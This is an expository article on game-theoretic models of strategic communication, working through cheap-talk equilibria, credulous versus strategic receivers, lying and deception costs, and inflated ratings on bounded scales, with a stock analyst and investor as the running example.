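# Credulous receivers and stable lying in communication games

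## Why lies should fail against receivers who understand the sender

A communication game models a situation in which one party, the sender, knows something that another party, the receiver, has to act on, and a message is the only link between them. Philosophers use these games to study how words acquire meaning, while economists mostly use them to study advice, where the two parties' interests often differ. When they differ, the sender has a reason to mislead, and a receiver who knows this has a reason to discount the message.

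In standard models, a sender cannot use lies to push a receiver's actions in the same direction time after time if the receiver understands what the sender wants and how the sender chooses words. This fits poorly with ordinary experience of salesmen and election campaigns. Vincent Crawford's *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2001) described lying as important but hard to explain with standard methods, because those methods assume that people's expectations are correct on average. Later research dropped that assumption for some receivers and let them take messages at face value.

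### An analyst with a stake

In one example, a stock analyst advises an investor. The analyst has studied a company and knows what share of her savings the investor should put into it. This share is the state, x, and before hearing from the analyst, the investor considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The analyst's employer earns more when people hold the stock, so the analyst wants her to hold 12 percentage points more than she should. This gap is the bias, b = 0.12. The analyst sends a message, m, and the investor chooses a holding, a.

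The investor's loss is (a − x)² and the analyst's is (a − x − b)², where a is the investor's action, x is the true state and b is the analyst's bias. Because the losses are squared, both mind a large miss far more than a small one. When x is 0.40, the best action for the investor is 0.40, but the analyst prefers 0.52. The investor knows all of this, including the size of the bias, except the value of x. The analyst's message is cheap talk, which means that sending it adds nothing to the analyst's loss, nobody can verify it, and it commits nobody to anything.

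This is the simplest version of a model that Crawford and Sobel (1982) set out in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In a survey, Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) list stock reports among the model's applications, along with legislative debate, credit ratings and announcements by the US central bank.

A solution to the model is an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Here, the analyst must choose the best words given how the investor interprets them, and the investor must interpret them correctly given how the analyst chooses them.

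### Why full honesty unravels

Suppose the investor believes every number she hears. When x is 0.40, the analyst says 0.52 and she believes him, which is exactly what he wanted. An investor who knows the bias subtracts 0.12. An analyst who expects the subtraction says 0.64. She then subtracts 0.24, he inflates his report again, and the adjustments never settle.

The same problem arises with any code that gives each state its own message, which economists call a separating equilibrium, whether or not the messages are numbers. The investor could decode every message and would hold exactly x. The analyst who sees 0.40 would then do better to send the message for 0.52, so the messages would no longer reliably reveal the state.

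Vague messages can survive, but there is a limit to how precise they can be. Suppose two messages lead to two different holdings, one low and one high. The analyst picks the message whose holding is closer to x + b, so he sends the low message when x is below a cut-off and the high one when x is above it. He is indifferent at the cut-off, where x + b is halfway between the two holdings, so the cut-off is b below the halfway point. The low holding is the investor's best response to states below the cut-off, so it cannot be above the cut-off. The two holdings must therefore be at least 2b apart, or 0.24 in the example, and only a limited number of holdings that far apart fit between 0 and 1.

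So the analyst in effect reports only which of a few intervals x lies in. Crawford and Sobel proved this for a much wider class of preferences and probabilities than those used here. In a *Corrigendum* to the 1982 paper, Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof.

### The two-interval case

Within an interval every state is equally likely, so the investor's best holding is the midpoint. At each boundary, the analyst must be indifferent between the midpoints of the two adjoining intervals. This condition makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it. *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication* (2026) derives the same rule, boundary by boundary, in a variant where the size of the disagreement depends on a second quantity.

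With b at 0.12, the step is 0.48. Two intervals of lengths L and L + 0.48 must add up to 1, so L is 0.26. The analyst sends one message when x is below 0.26 and another when it is above. The investor holds 0.13 after the first message and 0.63 after the second.

At x = 0.26 the analyst is indifferent between the two holdings, because his ideal holding of 0.38 is 0.25 away from both 0.13 and 0.63. At x = 0.25 his ideal is 0.37, slightly closer to the low holding, and at x = 0.27 it is 0.39, slightly closer to the high one. Three intervals are impossible because their lengths would have to be L, L + 0.48 and L + 0.96, and 0.48 and 0.96 alone add up to more than 1.

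The upper interval is nearly three times as long as the lower one. The analyst is tempted to overstate, so a high message has to cover a wide range of states, which keeps the investor's response to it modest. Low messages go against the analyst's interest, so they can be more precise.

A smaller bias allows finer talk. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, give exact solutions for four sizes of bias:

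| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Investor's average loss | Analyst's average loss | Analyst's average loss if he were always honest and she believed him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.0132 | 0.0148 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.0263 | 0.0327 | 0.0064 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.0352 | 0.0496 | 0.0144 |

The last two columns show that the analyst also loses from his own ability to lie. With a bias of 0.12, he would cut his average loss by about 70 percent if he could commit to honesty before seeing x. He can't do this in cheap talk, so he is tempted to lie once he has seen x.

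*Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) gives thresholds by which an equilibrium can have at most two intervals when b is at least 1/12 and below 1/4. When b is 1/4 or more, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which messages carry no information and strategic receivers ignore them. The investor then holds 0.50 whatever she hears, and her average loss is 0.0833.

Babbling is also possible when the bias is small. If the investor ignores every message, the analyst has no reason to make his messages informative, and if they are uninformative, she is right to ignore them. The same game can therefore have several equilibria, one for each number of intervals up to the maximum. Crawford and Sobel favoured the most informative one, partly because both sides prefer it before x is known. The model does not guarantee that players will reach that equilibrium, and senders in laboratory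 experiments tend to reveal even more than it allows.

### Right on average, in words that could be any words

The investor makes mistakes in these equilibria, but not systematic ones. She holds 0.13 in 26 percent of cases and 0.63 in the other 74 percent, which averages to 0.50, the same as the average of x. The analyst wanted an average of 0.62. His bias makes the advice coarser, which leaves both of them worse off, but it does not change her average holding.

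The result holds for each message separately. Strategic receivers, whom many papers call sophisticated, know the sender's strategy and draw the correct inference from each message. After any given message, they choose the average of the states that lead to it. They can do this without detecting individual lies, because they only need to know which states usually lead to that message.

The argument does assume that the receiver knows the sender's bias. John Morgan and Phillip Stocken studied stock reports where the investor cannot tell whether an analyst shares her interests or wants her to buy too much. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2020) explains that the honest analysts lend credibility to the biased ones, who can then mislead her more in particular cases. She still allows for the mix of analysts, so her errors cancel out across those she might be hearing from.

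The other feature is that nothing above depends on which words serve as the two messages. They could be "sell" and "buy", or "buy" and "strong buy", as long as the investor knows which message goes with which interval. The philosopher David Lewis illustrated this with the story of Paul Revere, which Blume and colleagues retell. The sexton of Old North Church hangs one lantern if British troops are coming by land and two if by sea, but the reverse code would have worked equally well.

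Sobel formalizes this. If the sender swaps the messages in any equilibrium of a cheap-talk game and the receiver swaps her interpretations to match, the result is another equilibrium with the same actions in every state. In one version of the two-interval equilibrium, the analyst truthfully says "x is below 0.26" or "x is above 0.26". In another, the analyst exchanges the two sentences, so every statement is false, and the investor makes the same choices as before.

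This makes exaggeration hard to study. Inflation is the amount by which a message exceeds the true state, and in pure cheap talk that amount depends on an arbitrary choice of labels. Sobel reports a partial solution from joint work with Navin Kartik. If messages have a natural order, and both players must treat higher messages as indicating higher states, then a standard procedure for discarding weak strategies leaves only equilibria in which senders use the top of the scale. Everyone exaggerates if the messages are read literally, but no one is fooled and the exaggeration changes nobody's action.

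### When interests are wholly opposed

The analyst and the investor both want her to hold more when the company is better. Without that shared interest, as in a zero-sum game, even vague communication disappears. The receiver can always ignore the message, so talk cannot leave her worse off in equilibrium. The sender can always say the same thing in every situation, so talk cannot leave him worse off either. Since one player's gain would be the other's loss, talk cannot benefit either of them.

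In Crawford's version, a sender announces which of two actions he intends to take, and then both sides act at once in a zero-sum game. In equilibrium the announcement is uninformative and the receiver ignores it, so a general who tells the enemy where he will land should have no effect. Crawford objected that such a theory allows no successful misrepresentation, which he wanted to explain.

### Lying, deception and damage

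We have used "lie" and "fool" loosely so far, but Sobel's paper distinguishes between them. He starts by assuming a common language, in which each message has an accepted literal meaning, such as "x is 0.52" or "x is above 0.26". The players know these meanings but don't have to follow them.

A lie is a message whose literal meaning the sender believes to be false. This definition does not depend on the sender's intentions or the receiver's reaction. A vague but correct statement is true, though Sobel does not count it as the whole truth.

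Sobel defines deception by its effect on the receiver's beliefs. A message is deceptive if another available message would have brought her closer to the truth. Formally, the deceptive belief is a mix of the belief the better message would have produced and extra weight on false states. Suppose companies are equally likely to be strong or weak, and the analyst calls every strong company and half of the weak ones "strong". An investor who hears "strong" correctly infers a two-thirds chance that the company is strong. If it is in fact weak, she gives the truth only a one-third chance, whereas hearing "weak" would have made her certain of it. Sobel counts this as deception even though she drew the correct statistical inference from the message.

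Sobel reports that Kartik, Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani use a narrower definition, which counts a belief as false only if it conflicts with prior information and with how the sender actually behaves. Under that definition, nobody is deceived in a standard equilibrium, and this is the sense in which senders cannot systematically fool strategic receivers.

A message damages the receiver if another available message would have led her to an action that served her better. This happens in the two-interval equilibrium. At x = 0.30 the analyst sends the high message and the investor holds 0.63, although 0.13 would have been closer to her ideal. The same happens for every x between 0.26 and 0.38. If the message reads "x is above 0.26", it damages her even though it is true. It also does not meet Sobel's formal test for deception, because the only other message in use would have ruled out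 the true state. The investor knows that she will sometimes be damaged this way, but she is still better off listening, because ignoring the analyst would more than double her average loss.

A lie need not deceive anyone. Sobel's example is a letter of recommendation that overstates a candidate's abilities. If every referee overstates and every employer discounts the letters by the right amount, the employers form accurate beliefs despite the lies. Such talk is usually called puffery. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, add the reverse case, in which a literally true statement misleads a reader who expects bias. An investor who always subtracts 0.12 from an analyst's report will estimate 0.28 when an honest analyst reports 0.40.

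### Receivers who act on the literal message

Whether a message deceives depends on who reads it. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, judges a claim by its effect on a consumer who acts reasonably. Sobel points out that such a consumer might be fully rational or might simply believe what she reads.

He calls the second kind credulous, though many papers use the term "naive" instead. A credulous receiver believes the literal message and acts on it. If she is told that x is 0.52, she believes it is 0.52. If she is told only that x is above 0.26, she estimates it at 0.63, the average of the states consistent with the message. Every lie therefore leads her to rule out the true state.

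In models of stable lying, a fraction α of investors is credulous and the rest are strategic, and the analyst cannot tell them apart. Sending a message still costs him nothing, but his payoff now depends directly on the words he picks, so economists no longer call this cheap talk. The relabelling argument also fails. If analysts swapped the meanings of "buy" and "sell", strategic investors would adjust, but credulous ones would still buy when they read "buy". Because the literal scale now matters to the analyst, we can ask how far above the truth he will report, and the answer depends on α. An analyst who sees 0.40 and writes 0.52 will leave credulous investors believing exactly 0.52, however heavily strategic investors discount his report.

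## How a mixed audience sustains inflated messages

An analyst who wants a mixed audience to believe 0.52 reports a higher number, because the strategic investors discount his report. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) show in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* that when the state has no upper limit, he overstates it by b/α, the bias divided by the credulous share of the audience.

A share of someone's savings cannot exceed 1, so this example uses a different state. Let x be a company's profit next year in millions of dollars, which is negative if the company loses money. The investor's action, a, is now her estimate of the profit, and the analyst's loss is still (a − x − b)².

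### One investor who may be credulous

Suppose the analyst writes to a single investor. With probability α she is credulous and takes his number as her estimate, so a = m. With probability 1 − α she is strategic. He cannot tell which type she is.

We look for a separating equilibrium, so a strategic investor can work back from the report to the profit. Write s(m) for the profit she infers from report m. An analyst who knows x and reports m expects to lose

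(1 − α)(s(m) − x − b)² + α(m − x − b)².

The first term is his loss if the investor is strategic and the second his loss if she is credulous. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, go through the solution in steps. At the best report, a slightly higher or lower number makes no difference to the expected loss, so its derivative with respect to m is zero:

(1 − α)(s(m) − x − b)s′(m) + α(m − x − b) = 0.

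Here s′(m) is the rise in the strategic investor's estimate when the report rises by one unit. In equilibrium she infers the profit correctly, so s(m) = x and the first bracket equals −b. This leaves

α(m − x − b) = (1 − α)b s′(m).

Now try a report that always overstates by the same amount, m = x + c. The strategic investor subtracts c, which makes s′(m) equal to 1. The condition becomes α(c − b) = (1 − α)b, and solving for c gives c = b/α. The analyst reports

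m = x + b/α.

When the strategic investor subtracts b/α, the analyst's expected loss is a parabola in m with its minimum at this report, so no deviation, large or small, reduces it. The derivation doesn't use the probabilities of different profits, so the formula holds whether high profits are common or rare.

### Why he stops at four

If b = 1 and α = 0.25, the overstatement is 4. When the true profit is 10, the analyst wants the investor to believe 11, and he reports 14. The table compares this report with others he could send while the strategic investor keeps subtracting 4.

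| Report | Strategic investor's estimate | Credulous investor's estimate | Analyst's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 10 | 19 |
| 11 | 7 | 11 | 12 |
| 13 | 9 | 13 | 4 |
| 14 | 10 | 14 | 3 |
| 15 | 11 | 15 | 4 |

Raising the message from 14 to 15 would bring a strategic investor to the estimate the sender wants. It would also move a credulous investor's estimate from 3 above the sender's ideal to 4 above it, and because losses are squared, this hurts the sender more than the move from 2 above to 3 above. At 14, the gain and loss from a slightly higher message cancel, because the strategic investor's estimate is 1 below the ideal with probability 0.75 and the credulous investor's is 3 above it with probability 0.25.

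When the message is 14, the strategic investor makes no error, while the credulous one is wrong by 4 and loses 16. The analyst loses 1 in three cases out of four and 9 in the fourth, an average of 3. For any bias b and credulous share α, his average loss is b²(1/α − 1).

He would like to report a lower number. If both kinds of investor took an honest report at face value, he would lose only 1. But a strategic investor expects inflation and would read an honest 10 as 6, which is why the top row shows him losing 19 for an honest report.

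The second row shows the report the analyst would send to an investor he knew to be credulous. It overstates by 1, just enough to bring her to his ideal. When he is unsure of her type, he adds another 3 units because she might be strategic, so a credulous investor ends up further from the truth when the analyst thinks she is probably strategic. The overstatement grows as the credulous share α shrinks, reaching 10 when α is 0.10 and 100 when α is 0.01. When α is zero, the formula no longer applies and the game is cheap talk again.

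Kartik and colleagues point out that the analyst only needs to believe the investor might be credulous, even if she isn't. If every investor is strategic and knows that the analyst thinks each has a 0.25 chance of being credulous, he still adds 4, they still subtract it, and his reports mislead nobody.

### What the balance depends on

The analyst limits his exaggeration because he wants investors to estimate x + b, and a credulous investor who goes far beyond that hurts him. A salesman on commission has no such ideal estimate, because he gains from every extra unit sold. If some buyers are credulous and there is no penalty for lying, he always gains by claiming more, and only a ceiling on what he can claim would stop him. The formula b/α therefore applies only to senders who want to move people by a limited amount.

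The balance also requires that both kinds of investor read the same report. An analyst who could pick out the credulous ones would send them x + b and play the ordinary cheap-talk game with everyone else. *Troll Farms* (2024) makes this comparison in a model of fake accounts that try to win votes for a government, where some voters form their beliefs as if the fake accounts did not exist. If the operator can target these voters separately, its strategy towards the others does not change, but if it cannot, even a small fraction of them changes the best slant for everybody. With only strategic voters and no costs, the operator does best to send anti-government messages to the government's own supporters. This is no longer the best choice when credulous voters may be among the readers, because the credulous voters would respond by voting against the government.

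The game has equilibria other than m = x + b/α. Ottaviani and Squintani showed that it can also have interval equilibria, like those of cheap talk, when the credulous share is small enough. These require strategic receivers to react in rather implausible ways to reports that nobody sends. Kartik and colleagues concentrate on separating equilibria, as is common in models where messages are costly. They give reasons to expect that a standard test of such reactions would leave only separating equilibria, but they do not prove that play must end up there.

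### A market instead of one investor

Stock analysts usually publish to a whole market, and what matters to the analyst may be total demand for the stock. Suppose a fraction α of investors is credulous and he cares only about the average estimate. His loss is now

((1 − α)s(m) + αm − x − b)².

If strategic investors infer x correctly, the average estimate is (1 − α)x + αm. Setting this equal to his ideal, x + b, gives m = x + b/α again. With the earlier numbers, three quarters of the market estimates 10 and one quarter estimates 14. The average is 11, his ideal, so his loss is zero instead of 3.

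With a single investor, the estimate also averaged 11 over the chance that she was credulous. But the spread hurt the analyst, because he always faced one person whose estimate was either 1 too low or 3 too high for him. In a market, the two errors offset each other in the average estimate, so the spread no longer hurts him. Each credulous investor still loses 16.

Kartik and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that any sender who cares about the average response of a partly credulous audience has an equilibrium in which he gets his ideal outcome in every state, however small the credulous share. It is the only smooth separating equilibrium in which reports do not fall as the state rises. The proof assumes no limit on what the sender can claim, because when few readers are credulous, he has to change each one's response a lot to shift the average.

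In cheap talk, the analyst's bias doesn't change the average action. With a mixed audience, it moves the average by its full amount, even though he reveals everything to strategic investors. A mixture of honest and biased analysts, as in Morgan and Stocken's model, can explain why biased analysts are more optimistic than unbiased ones, but not why recommendations are too optimistic on average, because strategic investors adjust for the mixture. The presence of credulous investors can explain both patterns.

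Credulous investors change the case for regulation. In the cheap-talk model, a bank loses from its own conflict of interest, so it should want to separate its research from its investment banking voluntarily. A bank that can mislead some investors lacks this motive. Kartik and colleagues see this as a possible reason to require "Chinese walls" between the two businesses, which would protect credulous investors without affecting strategic ones, who decode the reports anyway.

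### Readers who discount by a fixed amount

Few people believe every number an analyst publishes. Kartik and colleagues therefore allow for partly credulous receivers, who suspect exaggeration but do not work out how much. Such a receiver follows a fixed rule φ(m), which turns each report m into an estimate that is no higher than the report and increases with it.

The analyst knows the rule φ that these readers apply to his report, so he chooses the report m for which φ(m) equals x + b/α, the estimate he needs them to reach. Suppose they always subtract 2. When profit is 10, he writes 16 and they arrive at 14, which makes them exactly as wrong as people who believe every word. If profits cannot be negative and readers halve every figure, he writes 28 and they again arrive at 14.

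Investors who subtract a fixed discount gain no protection, because the analyst raises the numbers in the report to offset it. A larger fixed discount would fail in the same way. Strategic investors avoid this problem because they base their discount on the analyst's actual strategy and adjust it when the strategy changes. To know that 4 is the right number to subtract from a report written for fully credulous readers, they need to know the share of credulous investors as well as the analyst's bias.

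This works only if the rule has no upper limit. A reader who refuses to believe in any profit above 12, whatever the report, cannot conclude that profit is 14. Her refusal acts as a ceiling on claims, which changes the equilibrium.

### When the state has a lowest value

Many quantities have a floor. Kartik and colleagues give the example of an estate agent who forecasts the future price of a property, which cannot fall below zero. In a market where the sender cares about the average response, the floor does not affect inflation, which is b/α at every value. With a single receiver who may be credulous, inflation is below b/α at the floor and rises as the quantity increases.

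An agent with the worst possible property has no lower types to separate himself from, and a strategic buyer cannot infer anything worse than the truth. He can therefore send the report that works best on a credulous buyer, x + b. Economists usually take this as the starting point, although others are possible. An agent with a better property has to distinguish himself from agents with slightly worse ones, who would like to copy his report.

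The earlier condition, α(m − x − b) = (1 − α)b s′(m), then traces out the rest. Near the floor the left side is almost zero, so s′(m) must be too. A strategic buyer's estimate hardly moves with the report, which means that the report has to climb steeply as the state rises. Write v for the inflation m − x. With b = 1 and α = 0.25, the solution is

x = −(v − 1) − 3 ln((4 − v)/3).

Inflation is 1 at the floor, 2 when x is about 0.22, 3 when x is about 1.30 and 3.9 when x is about 7.3. It approaches 4 but never reaches it. The simple formula is therefore a good approximation except close to the floor, where lies are smaller. A strategic buyer can still recover the true state from every report.

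### Costs of lying

Inflated language does not require credulous receivers. A sender may also pay directly for saying something false. Auditors may catch him, he may need time and money to falsify the accounts, or he may simply dislike lying. Suppose every investor is strategic and the analyst's loss is

(s(m) − x − b)² + k(m − x)²,

where k measures how costly lies are. The same steps as before give k(m − x) = b s′(m). If the overstatement is constant, s′(m) is 1 and the overstatement is b/k. When profits have a floor of zero, the analyst tells the truth at the floor and inflation rises towards b/k as x grows. With b = 1 and k = 1/3 it tends to 3.

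At every state this inflation is 1 less than with the possibly credulous buyer. As *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) explains, a receiver who is credulous with probability α affects the sender as a lying cost of k = α/(1 − α) would, which is 1/3 for α = 0.25. But the least costly report is the truth, x, for a sender with a lying cost, and x + b for a sender facing a credulous receiver, because that report brings the receiver to the sender's ideal. Inflation with a possibly credulous receiver is therefore b + b/k = b/α, or 1 + 3 = 4 in the example.

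In both cases, a steady overstatement can be an equilibrium only if each extra unit of exaggeration hurts the sender more than the last. If the analyst paid a flat fine for any false statement, he could add another million to a lie without increasing the fine.

The two cases differ in their receivers. When lying is costly and every investor is strategic, each subtracts the expected inflation and learns the true profit, so the analyst lies in almost every state but deceives nobody. Inflated reference letters are puffery of the same kind. This fits Sobel's result that a separating equilibrium never involves deception, because every message leaves the receiver with accurate beliefs.

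The lies don't benefit the analyst either. Far above the floor, his overstatement of 3 lowers his payoff by 3²/3 = 3, and he loses another 1 because the estimate is below his ideal. He keeps overstating because investors would interpret an honest report of 10 as 7. Kartik compares this with Michael Spence's model of education, in which workers pay for schooling that doesn't make them more productive, only to distinguish themselves from less able workers.

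Kartik's own model has a highest possible state, which forces some senders at the top to make the same claim. Below that range, reports again approach the truth as the penalty for lying becomes very large, and language becomes extremely inflated as the penalty becomes very small. He suggests that an analyst whose pay and reputation depend on accuracy faces a larger penalty (a higher k) and should therefore exaggerate less.

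An observer who sees only the analyst's reports and the actual profits could not tell the two explanations apart. An average overstatement of 4 might come from one credulous investor in four or from a lying cost of 1/4. Investors' estimates would distinguish the two, because they are right if lying is costly and everyone is strategic, but too high by b on average if some investors are credulous.

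### Charging for the lie or for the false belief

A lie can leave beliefs accurate, so a law or a conscience might penalize the false statement, the false belief, or both. Bertomeu and Cheynel model the two penalties separately. Their sender wants the receiver's estimate to be as high as possible. His penalty for lying grows with the squared distance between his report and the one that the language prescribes, and his penalty for deception grows with the squared distance between the receiver's estimate and his own.

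In their model, language describes the facts imperfectly. One of their examples is a job applicant whose credentials are only a rough guide to her ability. The literally correct report lists her credentials, even when she knows that they overstate or understate her ability. Suppose ability has a variance of 1, the gap between credentials and ability has a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and the applicant knows her own ability exactly. Their formulas then give the following results, where c is the weight on lying and e is the weight on deceiving. The last column is the variance that remains in the employer's beliefs about ability, which would be 1 if the employer learned nothing.

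| c | e | Average overstatement | Employer's remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 5.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 9.10 | 0.01 |

With no deception cost, the applicant reports her credentials, including any errors in them, plus a constant. Lowering the lying cost then makes the constant larger and changes nothing else. A deception cost gives her a reason to correct for the errors, which makes her report more informative. The employer then responds to the report more strongly, which makes exaggeration more tempting. When there is a deception cost, lowering the lying cost lets the applicant correct the errors almost completely, but it also leads her to overstate her credentials by a very large and entirely predictable amount.

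If the lying cost shrinks towards zero while the deception cost remains, the employer learns everything the applicant knows, and both the overstatement and the applicant's losses grow without limit. At exactly zero, the equilibrium under study collapses into babbling. Formulas like b/α and b/k break at zero in the same way, because very precise communication in wildly inflated words requires at least a slight tie to literal meaning.

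Bertomeu and Cheynel conclude that the most efficient way to get nearly full information from the sender combines heavy penalties for deception with some tolerance for lying. This advice depends on their assumption that all receivers are strategic. An employer who took reports at face value would be wrong by 9.1 on average in the last row, compared with 0.62 in the row above.

Eilat and Neeman (2023), in *Communication with endogenous deception costs*, drop the lying cost. In their model, as in cheap talk, messages have no literal meaning, so there is no inflation to measure. The sender incurs a cost only when he distorts the receiver's belief by departing from the message she expects of him. He never does this in equilibrium, but the potential cost still affects what he can credibly convey. In the standard cheap-talk game with evenly distributed states, raising the cost has the same effect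 as reducing the bias, so the sender can use finer intervals.

Laboratory evidence suggests that some people care more about what their listeners believe than about whether their own words are literally true. In the experiment reported in *Deception Aversion* (Elmshauser, Friedman and Jo, 2025), many subjects lied to avoid deceiving someone, and an estimated 30 percent were deception-averse. A deception-averse analyst writing for strategic investors who expect inflation would have a reason to keep inflating, because those investors would discount a true number and end up with an estimate that is too low. If a quarter of his readers were credulous and took his report at face value, no single number could give every reader the right belief.

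### How an equilibrium can contain false beliefs

Calling this an equilibrium may seem odd when some investors are wrong. Kartik and colleagues themselves describe the false beliefs that deception exploits as incompatible with traditional equilibrium analysis, yet in their model a quarter of the investors believe that the company will earn 14 million when it will earn 10 million.

The equilibrium conditions apply only to the analyst, who chooses his best report given both kinds of investor, and to the strategic investors, who draw the correct inference from it. None of them can gain by deviating alone. The credulous investors follow a fixed rule, a = m, which enters the analyst's loss just as a schedule of fines would. A credulous investor could gain a great deal by subtracting 4 from the report, but this doesn't break the equilibrium, because the conditions don't cover players whose behaviour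 the model fixes in advance.

A fair objection is that the model assumes the deception it is meant to explain. Kartik and colleagues largely accept this. They write that deception follows "somewhat directly" from the presence of players who are not fully rational, both in their work and in Crawford's, and that they are interested in how fully rational players behave around them. They derive that behavior rather than assume it. When one investor in four believes what she reads, the analyst overstates by four times his bias, and the other three investors learn the exact truth from his false report.

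*Network-Induced Strategic Communication in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) argues that a fixed rule is a reasonable description of how people in social networks interpret messages, because working out what every message reveals when the senders also influence one another takes more computation than people can manage. They instead treat messages as independent and truthful. A persuasive sender who faces such an audience announces a multiple of his own opinion, capped at the end of the scale. If the audience were fully rational and his incentives were the same, he could convey only which interval his opinion lies in, as in Crawford and Sobel's model.

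The difficulty of the inference is a less convincing defence in the analyst's case. His credulous reader could compare a few years of forecasts with the profits that followed and find the same error of 4 every time, without understanding his motives or estimating α. The derivation rules this out by holding α fixed.

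## What happens when claims have a ceiling, and who gains from credulity

Many scales have a maximum, such as five stars for a restaurant or 100 percent for a forecaster's confidence. Kartik and colleagues give the example of a military expert advising on how to split a fixed budget between the air force and the army. On such scales, an analyst cannot overstate the highest states by the full b/α, because the report would exceed the maximum. Senders therefore make the same claim for a range of high states, and even strategic receivers cannot tell those states apart.

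Suppose the analyst now rates companies from 0 to 10. The state x is a company's true quality, with every value equally likely, and the investor's action is her estimate of it. The analyst wants her estimate to be half a point too high, so b = 0.5, and she is credulous with probability α = 0.5. Without a ceiling, he would add b/α = 1 to every rating, and a company with a true quality of 9.6 would get a 10.6.

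The ceiling matters only because credulous investors know where the scale ends. Ottaviani and Squintani note that if these investors took "10.6 out of 10" literally, the analyst could still reveal every state. In the model, a credulous investor treats any claim above 10 as 10, so she is slightly less naive than one who believes every word.

### Why the top ratings merge

In Ottaviani and Squintani's equilibrium, the analyst reports x + b/α when the state is below a cutoff, and a strategic investor works out the state from the report. Above the cutoff, if more than a quarter of investors are credulous, the analyst always reports 10, the top of the scale. A strategic investor who sees a 10 then estimates the state as the midpoint between the cutoff and 10.

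At the cutoff the analyst is indifferent between the two kinds of report. Write U for the top of the scale and put the cutoff at U − bK, so that K measures the length of the merged range in units of the bias. If he reveals the cutoff state, his expected loss is b²(1 − α)/α, as it was without a ceiling. If he reports U instead, a strategic investor's estimate misses his ideal by b(K/2 − 1) and a credulous investor's by b(K − 1). Setting the two losses equal and dividing by b² gives

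(1 − α)(K/2 − 1)² + α(K − 1)² = (1 − α)/α.

With α = 0.5, the larger solution is K = 2.4, so the cutoff is 10 − 0.5 × 2.4 = 8.8. At that state the analyst wants an estimate of 9.3. If he reports 9.8, a strategic investor estimates 8.8 and a credulous one 9.8. Both are 0.5 away from his ideal, so his expected loss is 0.25. If he reports 10, a strategic investor estimates 9.4 and a credulous one 10, which are 0.1 and 0.7 above his ideal. The squared errors are 0.01 and 0.49, so his expected loss is again 0.25.

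If a company is worth 8.7, rating it 10 would lower the sender's payoff by 0.34, so he prefers a rating that reveals its value, which lowers his payoff by 0.25. If the company is worth 8.9, a 10 lowers his payoff by only 0.18, so he reports 10. He could have reported 9.9 for that company, so he starts giving companies of different value the same rating before the ceiling forces him to. The 10 groups the company with better ones, which raises a strategic investor's estimate from 8.9 to 9.4. He never sends a rating between 9.8 and 10.

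Senders in laboratory experiments also crowd onto the highest messages, as do those in Kartik's model of lying costs, however high the cost.

### When fewer investors are credulous

If α falls to 0.3, the analyst overstates by 1.67 instead of 1. The cutoff drops to about 8.23 because the larger overstatement leaves less room below 10.

When α is below 0.25, the merged range splits into intervals, like those of cheap talk. With α = 0.2, the analyst overstates the state by 2.5 if it is below 7.37. He sends one message for states between 7.37 and 7.69 and another for all higher states. Both messages are very close to 10, perhaps 9.99 and 10. Strategic investors can tell which interval the state is in, while credulous ones estimate about 10 in both cases.

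The construction works only if the bias is small relative to the scale. Here the ratio b/U is 0.05, and under Ottaviani and Squintani's formulas it can be as high as about 0.28 when α is 0.5 and 0.16 when α is 0.3.

It also depends on how strategic investors would interpret ratings that the analyst never sends. With α = 0.5, the lowest rating he sends is 1, for a company worth 0. If strategic investors took a rating of 0.5 to mean a very bad company, he would rather send 0.5 for the company worth 0. A credulous investor would then make exactly the estimate he wants, a strategic one would still estimate 0, and his expected loss would halve. Ottaviani and Squintani rule this out by assuming that strategic investors interpret every rating below 1 as coming from a company worth 10.

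That assumption is hard to believe, but it has almost no effect at the top of the scale. Suppose inflation started at 0.5 for the worst company and rose, like the estate agent's. It would be within 0.001 of 1 by x = 3, and the cutoff would still be 8.8 to several decimal places.

### Who gains and who loses

The table gives average losses over all companies, calculated from the model with U = 10 and b = 0.5. The last row uses the most informative cheap-talk equilibrium, which has three intervals.

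| Credulous share α | Overstatement below the cutoff | Cutoff | Credulous investor's loss | Strategic investor's loss | Analyst's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 9.50 | 0.24 | – | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 8.80 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 1.67 | 8.23 | 2.47 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 2.50 | 7.37 | 5.21 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| 0 | – | – | – | 1.59 | 1.84 |

Strategic investors benefit from the presence of credulous investors because it makes the analyst's precise reports credible. Credulous investors do worse as they become rarer, because the analyst overstates more.

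The analyst also does better with a more credulous audience, so here he and the investors both gain from better communication. Better communication doesn't benefit both sides in every model with inflated language. In Bertomeu and Cheynel's model, the deception penalty that improves a sender's reports also raises his expected penalties for lying.

The first and last rows show that a wholly credulous audience does better than a wholly strategic one. When everyone is credulous, the analyst reports x + 0.5, or 10 if that would exceed the scale. The investor's estimate is never more than half a point too high, the same result as if she had let him choose it. A strategic audience learns only whether quality is below 1.33, between 1.33 and 4.67, or above 4.67. Ottaviani and Squintani base this result on Wouter Dessein's comparison of delegating a decision to an expert with asking for advice.

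An individual investor would still be better off being strategic. Credulity helps investors because the analyst knows the whole audience will believe him, so he has no reason to overstate by more than his bias. An investor who could commit to a rule in advance would do slightly better by believing ratings up to 9.5 and treating anything higher as 9.5, which would reduce her average loss from 0.242 to 0.233.

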